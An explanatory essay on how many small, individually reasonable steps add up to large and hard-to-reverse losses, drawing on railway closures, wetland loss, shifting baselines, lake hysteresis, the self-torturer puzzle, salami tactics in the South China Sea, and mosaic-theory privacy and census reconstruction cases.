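About 36 American states, beginning with Colorado in 1976, adopted sunset laws that required agencies to justify their existence periodically. By 1990, roughly a dozen of those states had suspended or repealed them. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few agencies, although they led to smaller reforms.

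These cases show that sunset clauses sometimes end programmes, but not how often the clause itself was responsible. Legislators tend to attach end dates to measures they already doubt, or use them to make a permanent policy look cheaper in the budget, so temporary and permanent laws differ from the start. The length of the term probably matters too. A heating grant that expires after one year would have few organised defenders, but officials would have only one winter's results to judge it by.

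## Small decisions in markets and in the environment

In a market, the separate choices of thousands of people can end a service they want to keep, without anyone asking them whether it should continue. The economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article of that name.

Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it ran in all weathers. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that many people went by car, bus or plane when they could, and the railway did not earn enough to continue. It ended the service in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay. Each traveller had only ever chosen how to make the next trip, but the railway had to decide once whether to keep the whole service.

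Someone who drove on Monday could take the train on Tuesday, so each choice to drive was easy to reverse. But each one also made the train service slightly less likely to survive. Kahn argued that a hundred people, each making their own choice, can together bring about a large change that they would not have voted for.

### A train that nobody pays to keep available

Suppose a railway costs £1 million a year to run. A thousand regular passengers each pay £700 a year in fares. Another 20,000 residents normally drive, but buy a £10 train ticket about once every two years, when snow closes the road. The regulars bring in £700,000 a year and the drivers £100,000, so the railway loses £200,000 a year and closes.

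Each driver would have paid a further £30 a year just to know the train was there, a total of £600,000, or three times the loss. But the railway could charge only for journeys, and drivers had no reason to buy one on a dry day. A public-spirited driver who bought ten unnecessary tickets would have spent £100 and reduced the loss to £199,900.

Economists call the £30 an option value, meaning what someone would pay, beyond the value of their expected journeys, to be able to use the service later. The drivers need somebody to pay for the empty seats. This differs from a network effect because they don't need one another on the train.

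Kahn suggested asking how much each resident would pledge every year in prepaid tickets to keep the service. He thought his own pledge would have been more than he actually spent. One economist's guess about himself is weak evidence, but later surveys come close to his test. For *The Wider Value of Rural Rail Provision*, Johnson, Jackson and Nash (2013) sent 2,000 questionnaires to residents near two lines in northern England. Residents chose between packages that combined a train or a replacement coach with different post office hours and council tax changes.

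Among people who lived in a place with a station, regular users valued having the train instead of a coach at about £88 a year, and those who took the train no more than once every six months valued it at £46. Infrequent users who lived further out, up to five kilometres from the line, showed no clear preference for the train.

So Kahn was right that people value a train they rarely use. But only about £12 of the £46 was for their own possible future use, while £19 was for benefits to others, such as friends, elderly people and future generations. A railway would struggle to collect that £19 from anyone.

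These figures come from 223 usable replies to hypothetical questions. In *Option value of public transport*, Geurs, Haaijer and van Wee found much higher values for two Dutch lines, about €168 a year for non-users. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is unrealistic because the survey offered no other public transport. A positive value also doesn't show that a line is worth keeping. If all 300 households in a village valued their train at £46 a year, the total would be about £14,000 a year, which would pay for few trains.

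### From train tickets to wetlands

In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to nature. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland through hundreds of decisions to convert small tracts, though nobody planned the overall loss. In the Florida Everglades, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time. Less water then flowed into the national park, droughts became more severe and fires burned hotter. Odum could not see how anyone would reverse the damage.

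Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked, but he cited no poll. His cases also differ from Kahn's in who bears the loss. In Ithaca, the loss fell on the same people who had stopped taking the train. A landowner who fills in two hectares of marsh gets a building plot, while most of the harm falls on neighbours whose houses flood and on fishermen whose catch bred there. The landowner might still fill in the marsh after seeing the total loss, so saving it would take a rule or a payment as well as better information.

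Odum wanted higher levels of government to decide such matters for whole regions, with advice from scientists who study whole ecosystems. He was not hopeful, because agencies tended to leave decisions to lower levels by default, and politicians found it easier to rule on a single tract of land than to plan a coastline.

### Shifting baselines

People can add up small losses only if they know what was there before. In a 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists in his field treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. He called this shifting baseline syndrome.

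Suppose a marsh shrinks by 1% a year and three wardens look after it in turn, for 23 years each. Each warden sees it shrink by about 21% from the size they first knew, but by the time the third retires, half the marsh has gone. The baseline resets with each new warden, just as it resets after every action in a stepwise check.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive their environment. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a richer environment or reported more decline. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources, where it appeared in 22 of 23 measures. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest.

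The review counted results by direction, whatever their size or statistical significance, and researchers who found no difference between ages may not have published. All the studies compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people for decades. A more basic difficulty is that many of the studies asked how much change people had noticed, and a 25-year-old who reports less change than a 70-year-old may be right about a shorter period. Even accurate reports of this kind are a problem for anyone relying on living memory to add up the damage.

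Baselines also affect how people judge recovery. In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) studied a new district of Harbin, China, where the number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. A resident who arrived in 2000 could reasonably call this a great success, while one who remembered the 1970s could point out that the river still had 15 fewer species than it did then. Written records let them agree on what happened, though they may still disagree about how many species are enough.

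### Why undoing the last step may not help

Hysteresis also makes the total hard to see, because the damage may appear late and may remain after people reverse the step that revealed it. The usual example is a shallow lake that receives phosphorus from sewage and farmland. While the water is clear, plants on the bottom hold the mud in place and shelter tiny animals that eat algae. If algae become thick enough to shade the plants, they die, wind stirs up the mud, and the water stays too dark for the plants to return.

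The lake then has two thresholds. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) gives 50 to 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre as an example of the range in which, according to the theory, a lake can be either clear or murky. Suppose a lake starts at 40 and each new housing estate adds 10. The lake is still clear after fifteen estates, when it reaches 190. The sixteenth takes it to 200 and the lake turns murky.

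If the town offsets the phosphorus from the sixteenth estate, the level returns to 190, but the lake stays murky, even at 150 and 100, where it used to be clear. It clears only below 50, so the town has to remove the phosphorus from all sixteen estates. After that, the level could climb most of the way to 200 again before the lake turned murky.

Ecologists have described similar pairs of states elsewhere. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, lists coral reefs that algae take over and dry grasslands that turn to bare soil. Fisheries can also recover slowly. Canada imposed a moratorium on fishing for northern cod in 1992 and lifted it only in 2024. But a slow recovery does not prove that there is a second threshold, since continued catches, a shortage of prey or changes in the water could also hold a stock down. Lakes can also recover slowly simply because phosphorus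 stored in the mud keeps leaking out for years.

The early evidence for true flips, or shifts between stable states, was weaker than the theory's fame suggests. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* quotes leading proponents as conceding that such shifts seemed easier to demonstrate in models than in the real world, though it also lists later evidence from lakes, reefs and a whole-lake experiment.

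Davidson and colleagues then tested the theory on shallow lakes, where it was supposed to be strongest, using data from 902 of them in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If lakes had two states, averaging several years of measurements should have separated them into two groups. Instead, averaging brought the lakes closer to a single line. Among 99 lakes with five years of data, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algal pigment in a single year and 83% in the five-year averages. These results make hysteresis a poor default assumption, but they don't rule it out in a particular lake, because the researchers mostly compared lakes with one another rather than following each one as its phosphorus rose and fell.

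Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues also rarely detected thresholds in a much broader analysis in 2020. Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues replied in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* (2021) that research on thresholds needs a variety of methods. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand worried that people who wait for a clear tipping point will overlook gradual changes that add up.

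If Hillebrand is right and there is no flip, removing even one estate's phosphorus does some good, so a town should be more hopeful about repair. But the first fifteen estates were also doing harm all along, so the town should be more concerned about the early steps.

### The self-torturer

Ithaca's travellers had no easy way to act together, and the marsh's landowners had conflicting interests. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes a similar trap for one person who acts alone and has a good memory.

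A person wears a device that passes electric current through the body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week they may try out the settings and compare them. Then they must either return to their previous setting or go up by one and receive $10,000. Outside these trials, they may never go down. The difference between neighbouring settings is too small to feel, so taking the money seems sensible every time. But the highest settings are so painful that the person would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

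Quinn made each step permanent, so a check on reversibility would stop the person at the start. But the trap would remain even if the steps were reversible. Suppose the person could go down one setting a week by repaying $10,000. At setting 1,000, the first step down would cost $10,000 and bring no relief they could feel. Someone who judged each step separately would refuse it and stay in agony, even though they could reverse every step.

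Quinn answered that the person should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will then look attractive. One objection is that any exact point is arbitrary. If 250 is a sensible place to stop, 251 can hardly be a disaster, and neither can 252. Quinn could reply that an arbitrary limit is much better than none, but the person still has to refuse $10,000 to avoid a difference they cannot feel.

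Other philosophers, including Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, reject the claim that the steps make no difference. Two settings that feel identical side by side may still differ in a way that comparing each with a third reveals. For instance, the person may be able to tell setting 251 from 230 but not 250 from 230.

Suppose the harm at setting n is equivalent to losing $20 × n². The step from n − 1 to n then does harm worth

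20 × (2n − 1)

dollars. The step to 250 costs $9,980 and is just worth taking, while the step to 251 costs $10,020 and is not. Someone who stopped at 250 would be $1.25 million better off overall. At 500 they would have gained nothing, and at 1,000 they would be $10 million worse off than when they began. On this view the person has merely failed to notice a small cost. Quinn would object that pain doesn't convert into dollars and add up like this, and anyone who agrees with him will need a resolution as well as a better measurement.

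The example also shows a weakness in comparing every step with the starting point. That comparison would reveal no problem until after setting 500, when the whole benefit had already gone.

Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to pollution in 2006, arguing that even a community with no conflicts of interest could gradually damage its environment to a point that everyone regrets. Pollution is usually an easier case than Quinn's, though, because instruments can measure changes that people swimming in the water wouldn't notice, such as an added microgram of phosphorus.

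### When small decisions add up well

Small decisions can work well in a market. If customers buy fewer rye loaves, a baker bakes fewer, and no collective decision is needed. The price of a loaf covers most of the cost of making it, and if people miss the rye bread, the baker can start again next week. A railway, however, has to pay for its track and staff whether or not the seats are full, and once it has sold the land and lost the staff, it can't reopen just because people have changed their minds.

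The economist Joel Waldfogel makes a related argument about products with high fixed costs and few potential buyers. As Organizations and Markets' *Waldfogel’s “Tyranny of the Market”* (2007) summarises it, nobody will make such a product even if some people would pay more than the cost of producing one more unit. A sceptical blogger on Econlib (2008) replied that markets had served some very unusual tastes, if slowly. Copyright problems took the Hong Kong film *The Killer* off the market, but another company reissued it about a year later. A film's withdrawal is relatively easy to reverse because a surviving copy can be reissued at almost no expense.

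Kahn did not conclude that governments should take over such decisions. He later chaired the agency that regulated American airlines and is best known for helping to deregulate them. Joskow and Noll write in *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917‐2010* that he recognised throughout his work both that markets were imperfect and that policies meant to improve them often made things worse.

The imaginary railway might have survived by selling the drivers a £10 annual pass and letting only pass holders board when snow closed the road. If all 20,000 drivers had bought one, the passes would have covered the £200,000 loss, and each driver would have paid a third of what the service was worth to them. This works because the railway can turn away people without a pass. The owner of a marsh can't sell flood protection in the same way, because the marsh protects every house nearby, including those whose owners refused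 to pay.

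## Salami tactics and faits accomplis in territorial disputes

In a territorial dispute, one side can plan the whole sequence and make each step just small enough for the other to let it pass, whereas nobody planned the loss of New England's marshes.

"The Art of Commitment", a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, compares salami tactics to the behavior of a child whose parents have forbidden it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper. Soon the parents are shouting at it not to swim too far out. Schelling argued that a promise to defend a border has the same weakness. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered across the line, so some intrusions are always too small to trigger a response, and often nobody knows exactly where the limit is. A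 challenger can test the limit, call the intrusion an accident if it meets resistance, and treat it as a precedent if it doesn't.

Salami tactics means taking territory or influence in slices, each too small to justify a war. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader who boasted in the late 1940s of slicing away his rivals' parties. A fait accompli is a gain taken all at once, which leaves the other side to accept it or escalate. Maass treats salami tactics as a series of small faits accomplis, but a single one can be large. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles and two million citizens but suffered only one casualty, according to the U.S. Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues against calling an invasion of Taiwan or the Baltic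 states a fait accompli, because it would be the conquest of a whole country.

### Ten islets

Suppose a country owns ten islets, each worth 2 to it, and would lose 5 by resisting a seizure. When a challenger takes the first islet, the country lets it go because 2 is less than 5. If it does the same for the other nine, it loses 20 in total, four times what it would have lost by resisting once. In general, if each of n slices is worth v and resisting means a loss of c, the defender can lose everything this way whenever v is less than c, even if n × v is much greater than c.

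With a running total, the country would know how much it had lost, but the next islet still might not be worth fighting for. If resistance saves only one islet, the country should yield every time. If resistance would stop the challenger for good, the country should resist at the start, accepting a loss of 5 to save 20.

The country probably doesn't know which is true. Let q be the probability that the challenger will take all the remaining islets if nobody resists, but would give up after meeting resistance once. Otherwise, resisting saves only the present islet. With m islets left after this one, resistance is worthwhile if

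v + q × m × v > c

Resisting at the first islet is worth it only if q is above 17%. That threshold rises to 38% at the sixth islet and 75% at the eighth. At the ninth, resisting isn't worth it even if the country is certain there is a plan. Each loss gives the country better evidence of a plan but leaves fewer islets that it could save by resisting.

A threat made at the outset to fight for any islet is hard to make credible, because once an islet has gone, carrying out the threat means losing 5 over something worth 2, and the challenger knows this. The challenger can also insist that this islet is the last. Maass lists the ability to calm fears of further seizures, costly retaliation and a low chance of reversal among the conditions that make salami tactics attractive. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, gives a hypothetical example in which the Soviet Union takes West Berlin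 by salami tactics. It sends a division to the border to keep things calm, closes the road into the city, and then lets East Germany offer to supply the hungry residents. The Americans could not be sure at any stage that an invasion had begun.

The defender's threat to fight looks even weaker if both sides know how many islets are in dispute and what each side would gain or lose by fighting. The defender won't fight for the tenth and last islet, so the challenger will take it whatever happened at the ninth. Resisting at the ninth therefore saves only the ninth, and the same reasoning works back to the first. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox. The usual solution is to assume that the challenger is unsure what sort of opponent it faces, so a defender who fights early may gain a reputation for fighting. Schelling similarly suggested that a country that can't defend every detail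 of its commitments might benefit from being thought occasionally unreasonable.

Treisman (2004) argues that the resulting presumption against appeasement is far too strong. One reason to doubt it is that fighting uses up ships and money. A country that loses half its navy defending the first islet may show great resolve, but its remaining territory may still be easier to take.

### When each slice makes the next one easier

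Losing an islet in this example doesn't make the country weaker, but land often brings taxes, soldiers or a better position. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide a territory between them. In each round the challenger chooses a new division, and the defender either accepts it or fights a war that eliminates one of them. Each side's odds of winning depend on how much land it held before the latest seizure. In the simplest version, a state with 40% of the land has a 40% chance of winning.

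The most that the challenger can then take in each round without provoking a war is

slice = c × (1 − δ)²

Here c is the defender's cost of war, measured so that holding all the land for one round is worth 1, and δ is the weight both sides give the next round compared with this one. If c is 2 and δ is 0.9, each slice is 2% of the land.

If land had no effect on military strength, the challenger could take 20% of it immediately and would then stop. When land does affect strength, a defender who looks ahead concedes much less at a time. But after ten rounds it has lost the same 20%, and the challenger keeps taking slices until the defender has nothing left. The defender foresees this but never does better by fighting, because the challenger keeps each slice small enough that yielding is just as good.

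Fearon found that salami tactics normally stop at a rough balance when extra territory adds little to a state's chance of winning a war, but that the weaker state usually disappears or nearly does when small gains bring a large advantage.

A defender should fight early if losing one slice would make it much weaker. Suppose each side holds half the land, with a river between them, and the challenger wants a bridgehead on the far bank. The bridgehead is 1% of the land but would cut the defender's chance of winning a war from 50% to 20%. With δ at 0.9, holding all the land for good is worth 10, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. Yielding leaves the defender with 0.49 for one round, after which a war would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 and the challenger could take the rest. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as territory of this kind. Both sides might prefer a deal in which the challenger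 took the bridgehead and stopped there, but once across the river it would have a strong incentive to take more.

Real defenders must also guess what the challenger wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, studied this problem with Britain in the 1930s in mind. A declining state should give way to a rising one with limited aims. If the rising state's aims are unlimited, the declining state should fight soon, before it gets weaker. Official claims offer some guidance, since Schultz and Goemans (2019), in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war*, observe that states have historically bargained over limited, well-bounded areas rather than all the land they hold. A government can enlarge its claims, but it has to do so publicly.

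### How often states seize land this way

The political scientist Dan Altman has collected the main data on such seizures. His *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) found that since 1918 states had gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by threatening an adversary into handing it over. His *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, against 13 cessions that followed a public threat. The gap is too large to result from how the terms are defined, although the count leaves out private threats, and some governments may give up land before anyone threatens them.

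Two-thirds of the seizures targeted an awkwardly placed island or a stretch of unclear border. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) adds that challengers have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Before 1945 they often started a war and then occupied a large area, whereas now they more often take a small area and try to avoid war.

Challengers don't always manage to seize territory without starting a war. Altman's 2026 book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, and New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"* reports the book's finding that miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945. Challengers pick the places where they expect the least resistance, so the share of past seizures that led to war would understate the danger of trying to seize a defended town.

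### From Mischief Reef to Scarborough Shoal

China claims most of the South China Sea, including reefs that Vietnam, the Philippines and others also claim. In 1988 it took several reefs in the Spratly Islands, and 64 Vietnamese died in a clash at one of them. Its later gains against the Philippines involved much less violence.

In early 1995 the Philippines discovered Chinese huts on stilts at Mischief Reef, about 240 kilometres from the Philippine island of Palawan. Chinese officials called them shelters for fishermen. If Beijing had ordered it, a boat crew could have taken them down in a few days. The Philippines could have removed them too, but it would have risked a fight with a much stronger navy, and American forces had left their Philippine bases in 1992.

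Around the end of 1998 China put up larger concrete buildings on Mischief Reef. Leaving now meant giving up a permanent post, and the Philippines could no longer remove it without attacking a garrison. In 2015 Chinese dredgers turned the reef into an artificial island of more than five square kilometres, with a runway. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that the reef lay in waters where the Philippines had the right to decide on such construction, but China rejected the ruling and the tribunal could not enforce it. By 2018, according to the American defence secretary, China had placed missiles on its artificial islands. Only China's top leaders could have ordered a withdrawal by then, and it would have meant abandoning an expensive air base without restoring the coral buried under the sand.

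China took control of Scarborough Shoal, about 220 kilometres from the main Philippine island of Luzon, without building anything there. In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at the shoal, but two Chinese government ships blocked it. At that point either side could still have withdrawn its ships. In June, American officials believed they had arranged for both sides to leave. The Philippine ships left, but the Chinese ships stayed, and Beijing denied having agreed to withdraw them.

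This reversed the two countries' positions. Schelling distinguished between deterrence, which discourages an opponent from acting, and compellence, which makes an opponent act. Deterrence is usually easier because the deterring side can wait, whereas the compelling side has to start something, set a deadline and convince the opponent that giving way will end the matter. Before June, China had to push the Philippines out, but afterwards it only had to stay, and the Philippines had to make it leave.

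China did relax its hold in late 2016, when President Duterte sought better relations, and Filipinos could again fish near the shoal. But they fished with China's permission, which it could withdraw. In November 2024 China published the baselines from which it measures territorial waters around the shoal. In August 2025 a Chinese warship and a Chinese coast guard ship collided while chasing a Philippine vessel nearby. The following month China announced a nature reserve on part of the shoal, and its ships still controlled access at the start of 2026.

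China's ships could leave Scarborough Shoal in a day, which makes it far easier to give back than Mischief Reef. But withdrawing has become politically harder. In 2012, China's leaders would only have had to order a few captains to leave. After 2025, they would also have to explain to their own public why they were leaving a place they had formally marked out as Chinese.

### Slices that failed, and plans that may not exist

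Defenders sometimes recover lost territory. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and Britain retook them by June, in a war that killed about 900 people. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India recaptured many of them, and Pakistan withdrew from the rest under American pressure.

A land grab can also be reversed without bloodshed. Schelling describes how French forces occupied part of northern Italy in 1945, intending to annex it, and declared that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman cut off supplies to the French army until the forces withdrew. This worked because France depended completely on American supplies, and few defenders have that kind of leverage.

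A state can easily mistake a single seizure for the first step in a plan. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) argues that the material or ethnic value of land mostly fails to explain seizures since 1945. People often take territory to be seen taking it, possibly because of the career incentives of military officers. If an ambitious officer took the first islet, the chance that the officer's state plans to take more may be low, and a forceful response could turn one officer's initiative into a national cause.

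China may not have planned the South China Sea sequence. It ran for thirty years under three Chinese leaders, with 17 years between the huts at Mischief Reef and the standoff at Scarborough Shoal. Vietnam and the Philippines had occupied Spratly reefs before China did, and Vietnam has recently been enlarging its own on a large scale. Chinese leaders may have been catching up with rivals and taking opportunities as they arose. Whether there was a plan matters for predicting what comes next, but the result for the Philippines is much the same, because a government can keep and build on a gain that nobody planned.

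### Red lines, tripwires and answers in kind

A red line is a public statement of what would trigger a response. In 2018 the Philippine foreign secretary said that Chinese construction at Scarborough Shoal would cross a red line. China had still built nothing there when it announced the nature reserve seven years later, so this warning and American ones may have helped. But China tightened its control in ways that the red line didn't cover. A challenger can tell from a precise line how far it can go, and it may test a vague line to find out. Altman's slides for the research company NSI (2018) accordingly call a clear declared policy no panacea.

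According to the same slides, tripwires are often the best tool. A tripwire is a force too small to stop an attack but likely to bring a larger response if the attacker kills its members. In the islet example, a tripwire makes a slice worth more than 2 to the defender, because lives and reputation are at stake as well as land. The Western garrison in Berlin is the classic case. Altman's finding that challengers prefer ungarrisoned places is consistent with this, although governments may also put garrisons where they would have fought anyway. Sending such a force can itself be a provocation, and even a fait accompli, according to the slides.

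In 1999 the Philippines deliberately ran an old warship, the Sierra Madre, aground at Second Thomas Shoal, near Mischief Reef, and it has kept a few marines on board ever since as a tripwire. China has not stormed the ship, but it has repeatedly blocked the boats that bring food and repair materials. Schelling explained why a blockade can get around a tripwire. It does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so there is no clear moment to respond. In June 2024 a Filipino sailor lost a thumb when Chinese coast guard crews, some carrying knives and axes, stopped a supply mission. The two governments reached an arrangement on supplies the next month.

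Answers in kind instead reduce what the defender loses by resisting. If the country with ten islets can undo a seizure at a loss of 1 rather than 5, it no longer has to give up an islet worth 2. In September 2023 China strung a floating barrier about 300 metres long across an entrance to Scarborough Shoal, and a Philippine coast guard diver cut it loose. That was a proportionate reply, but the Philippines would have no equally easy reply to a runway, so an answer in kind has to come early. It also gives the challenger something to answer, and two governments that each match the other's last small move can escalate a long way without either having decided to.

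## Disclosed information that cannot be taken back once combined

Once someone has worked out a secret, nobody can take it back. The loss is hard to foresee when several disclosures reveal the secret only in combination.

Suppose a clinic publishes a weekly count of its patients with HIV, and the count rises from 41 to 42. Between the two counts, Anna mentions on a neighbourhood message board that she has just joined the clinic. A neighbour who knows that nothing else changed there can conclude that Anna has HIV. This is an example of the mosaic effect, in which facts that are each harmless alone reveal something new when combined.

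If the clinic spotted the problem before the neighbour read the second figure, it could take the figure down and Anna's secret would be safe. After the neighbour had read it, the clinic could still delete the figure and Anna could still delete her post, but the neighbour would still know. Deleting either disclosure protects the secret only until someone combines them, and the clinic probably won't find out when that happens.

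Sometimes people can change the fact instead. A bank customer can replace a leaked password, and a navy can move a ship once an enemy knows its position, but Anna can't change her diagnosis.

### The mosaic theory in secrecy law

American officials have long used this idea to argue against releasing documents. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, but the agency can refuse on grounds such as national security. Judge Williams recounted in a 2019 appeals court opinion that the FBI's director, William Webster, had described Operation Mosaic, a test involving seemingly innocuous information released under the act, in a 1982 article. In 1985, in CIA v. Sims, the Supreme Court accepted that a detail that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with a broader view.

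*The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) traced how agencies and courts used the theory. The theory changed little for years, until agencies began to assert it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pozen considered it essentially valid, but objected that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse.

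Suppose a journalist asks how many lunches an army base served last month. The answer would suggest how many soldiers were there, and an adversary who also knew last year's figure might infer that some had left. The army could refuse to answer for that reason, but it could withhold the laundry bill or the bus timetable on the same grounds. It can't describe the dangerous combination in open court without helping the adversary, and it doesn't know which pieces the adversary already has. Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

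A refusal does have the advantage of being reversible, since the army can release the figure next year but can't recall it once it's out. But an agency that always preferred the reversible choice would never release anything. Pozen therefore wanted judges to examine these claims more closely. A judge could ask the army to show in private which other facts an adversary would combine with the number of lunches. This would catch lazy refusals, although the judge would still have to guess what the adversary knows.

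### Is a month of public journeys private?

The same idea later helped people challenge government surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so a court must first decide whether the police have carried out a search. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, explains that courts traditionally used a stepwise check, considering each step of an investigation separately. If an officer puts a key in a lock and then opens the door, a court asks first whether using the key was a search, and then whether opening the door was. If neither step was a search, the court concludes that the two together were not a search either.

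Investigators tracked Antoine Jones's car by GPS for 28 days, breaking their warrant's limits on time and place. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the tracking was a search. Anyone on the street could have seen any one of Jones's journeys, but the court reasoned that the whole month of them revealed more than the individual journeys did. The judges took this reasoning from the government's own secrecy cases, in a passage that the blog emptywheel quotes.

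The full D.C. Circuit then declined to rehear *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010). Chief Judge Sentelle dissented from that order, arguing that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads. He wrote, "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero."

Sentelle's arithmetic is right, but a series of journeys can reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. Driving to a hospital's cancer department every Tuesday for six weeks reveals a lot about the driver because the visits form a pattern, while a single drive to the hospital reveals little. Sentelle's other objection, that it is unclear at what point a series of public journeys becomes private, is harder to answer.

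The Supreme Court upheld the result in United States v. Jones (2012), but its reason was that the investigators had physically intruded on the car. In separate opinions, five of the nine justices also supported some form of the mosaic theory. Justice Alito accepted short-term tracking on public streets but considered longer tracking a search in most investigations, as Welty explains in *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking*. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of a phone's location records was a search, and left shorter periods undecided. *The Mosaic Theory’s Two Steps* describes the confusion that followed in the lower courts.

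In June 2026, the Supreme Court dealt with shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had obtained two hours of location data from Google, which logged phones about every two minutes. The government argued that obtaining so short a record was not a search. Justice Kagan replied for the majority that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer. A time limit would also be hard to apply. If police could freely take six hours of data, Kagan asked, could an officer take 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30? An allowance that restarted with each request would not limit the total amount of data collected.

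Kerr had made a similar recommendation in 2012, that courts should rule that certain steps are always searches, so that they need not decide whether steps that are not searches add up to one. The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. That is probably right for phone location records that police demand from a company, but it is less clear for cameras that read number plates, where a single sighting may still not count as a search. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* adds that the decision does not settle whether the government may buy revealing data from brokers.

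### Finding the person behind a record

Organisations often remove names from records before publishing them, but the remaining details can still identify people. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of the US population, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Philippe Golle later put the figure at about 63%.

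None of these facts identifies many people alone. In a country of 330 million, with ages spread evenly over 80 years, about 11,000 people share each date of birth. Suppose 10,000 people live in each postcode area. There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so the chance that none of a person's 9,999 neighbours has the same combination is

(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84

Sweeney had demonstrated the danger in the 1990s, after a Massachusetts agency released state employees' hospital records without names. She bought the list of voters in Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Six voters on the list had Weld's birth date, three of the six were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode area, so she was able to find Weld's hospital records.

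Film ratings can also identify people. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million ratings by nearly 500,000 unnamed customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings, even if two were wrong, would single out 99% of the records if the dates were known to within two weeks. They then compared the data with about 50 public profiles on the film website IMDb and found two convincing matches. That is a small sample, and most Netflix customers had no public profile to match. But the two people had chosen to publish only some of their opinions about films, and the match exposed their other ratings. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit, but it couldn't recall the copies of the data people had already downloaded.

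### Rebuilding census records from tables

Publishing totals instead of individual records may not prevent this. The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, many for single blocks, some of which had only one resident. The Bureau considered tables safer than individual records, which it released only as a sample and with no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people.

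Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). Their simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that the resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Together, the tables give a record that the Bureau's rules would have kept confidential. For larger blocks, the researchers used software to find sets of records that fitted all the tables.

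With 34 sets of tables and ages sorted into 38 groups, they proved that only one set of records was possible in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. With 32 of the 34, the figure had been 83 million. The last two contained only counts of people by race, but combining them with what the Bureau had already published exposed another 14 million records.

The Bureau's researchers had claimed that they could use such records to re-identify 179 million people. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, replied that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each assigns different identities. Abowd and colleagues calculated that any two reconstructions can differ in at most 20.1% of records nationally, and cannot differ at all in 70% of blocks. This answers Muralidhar's objection for the 97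 million records in those blocks, but not for every record in the country.

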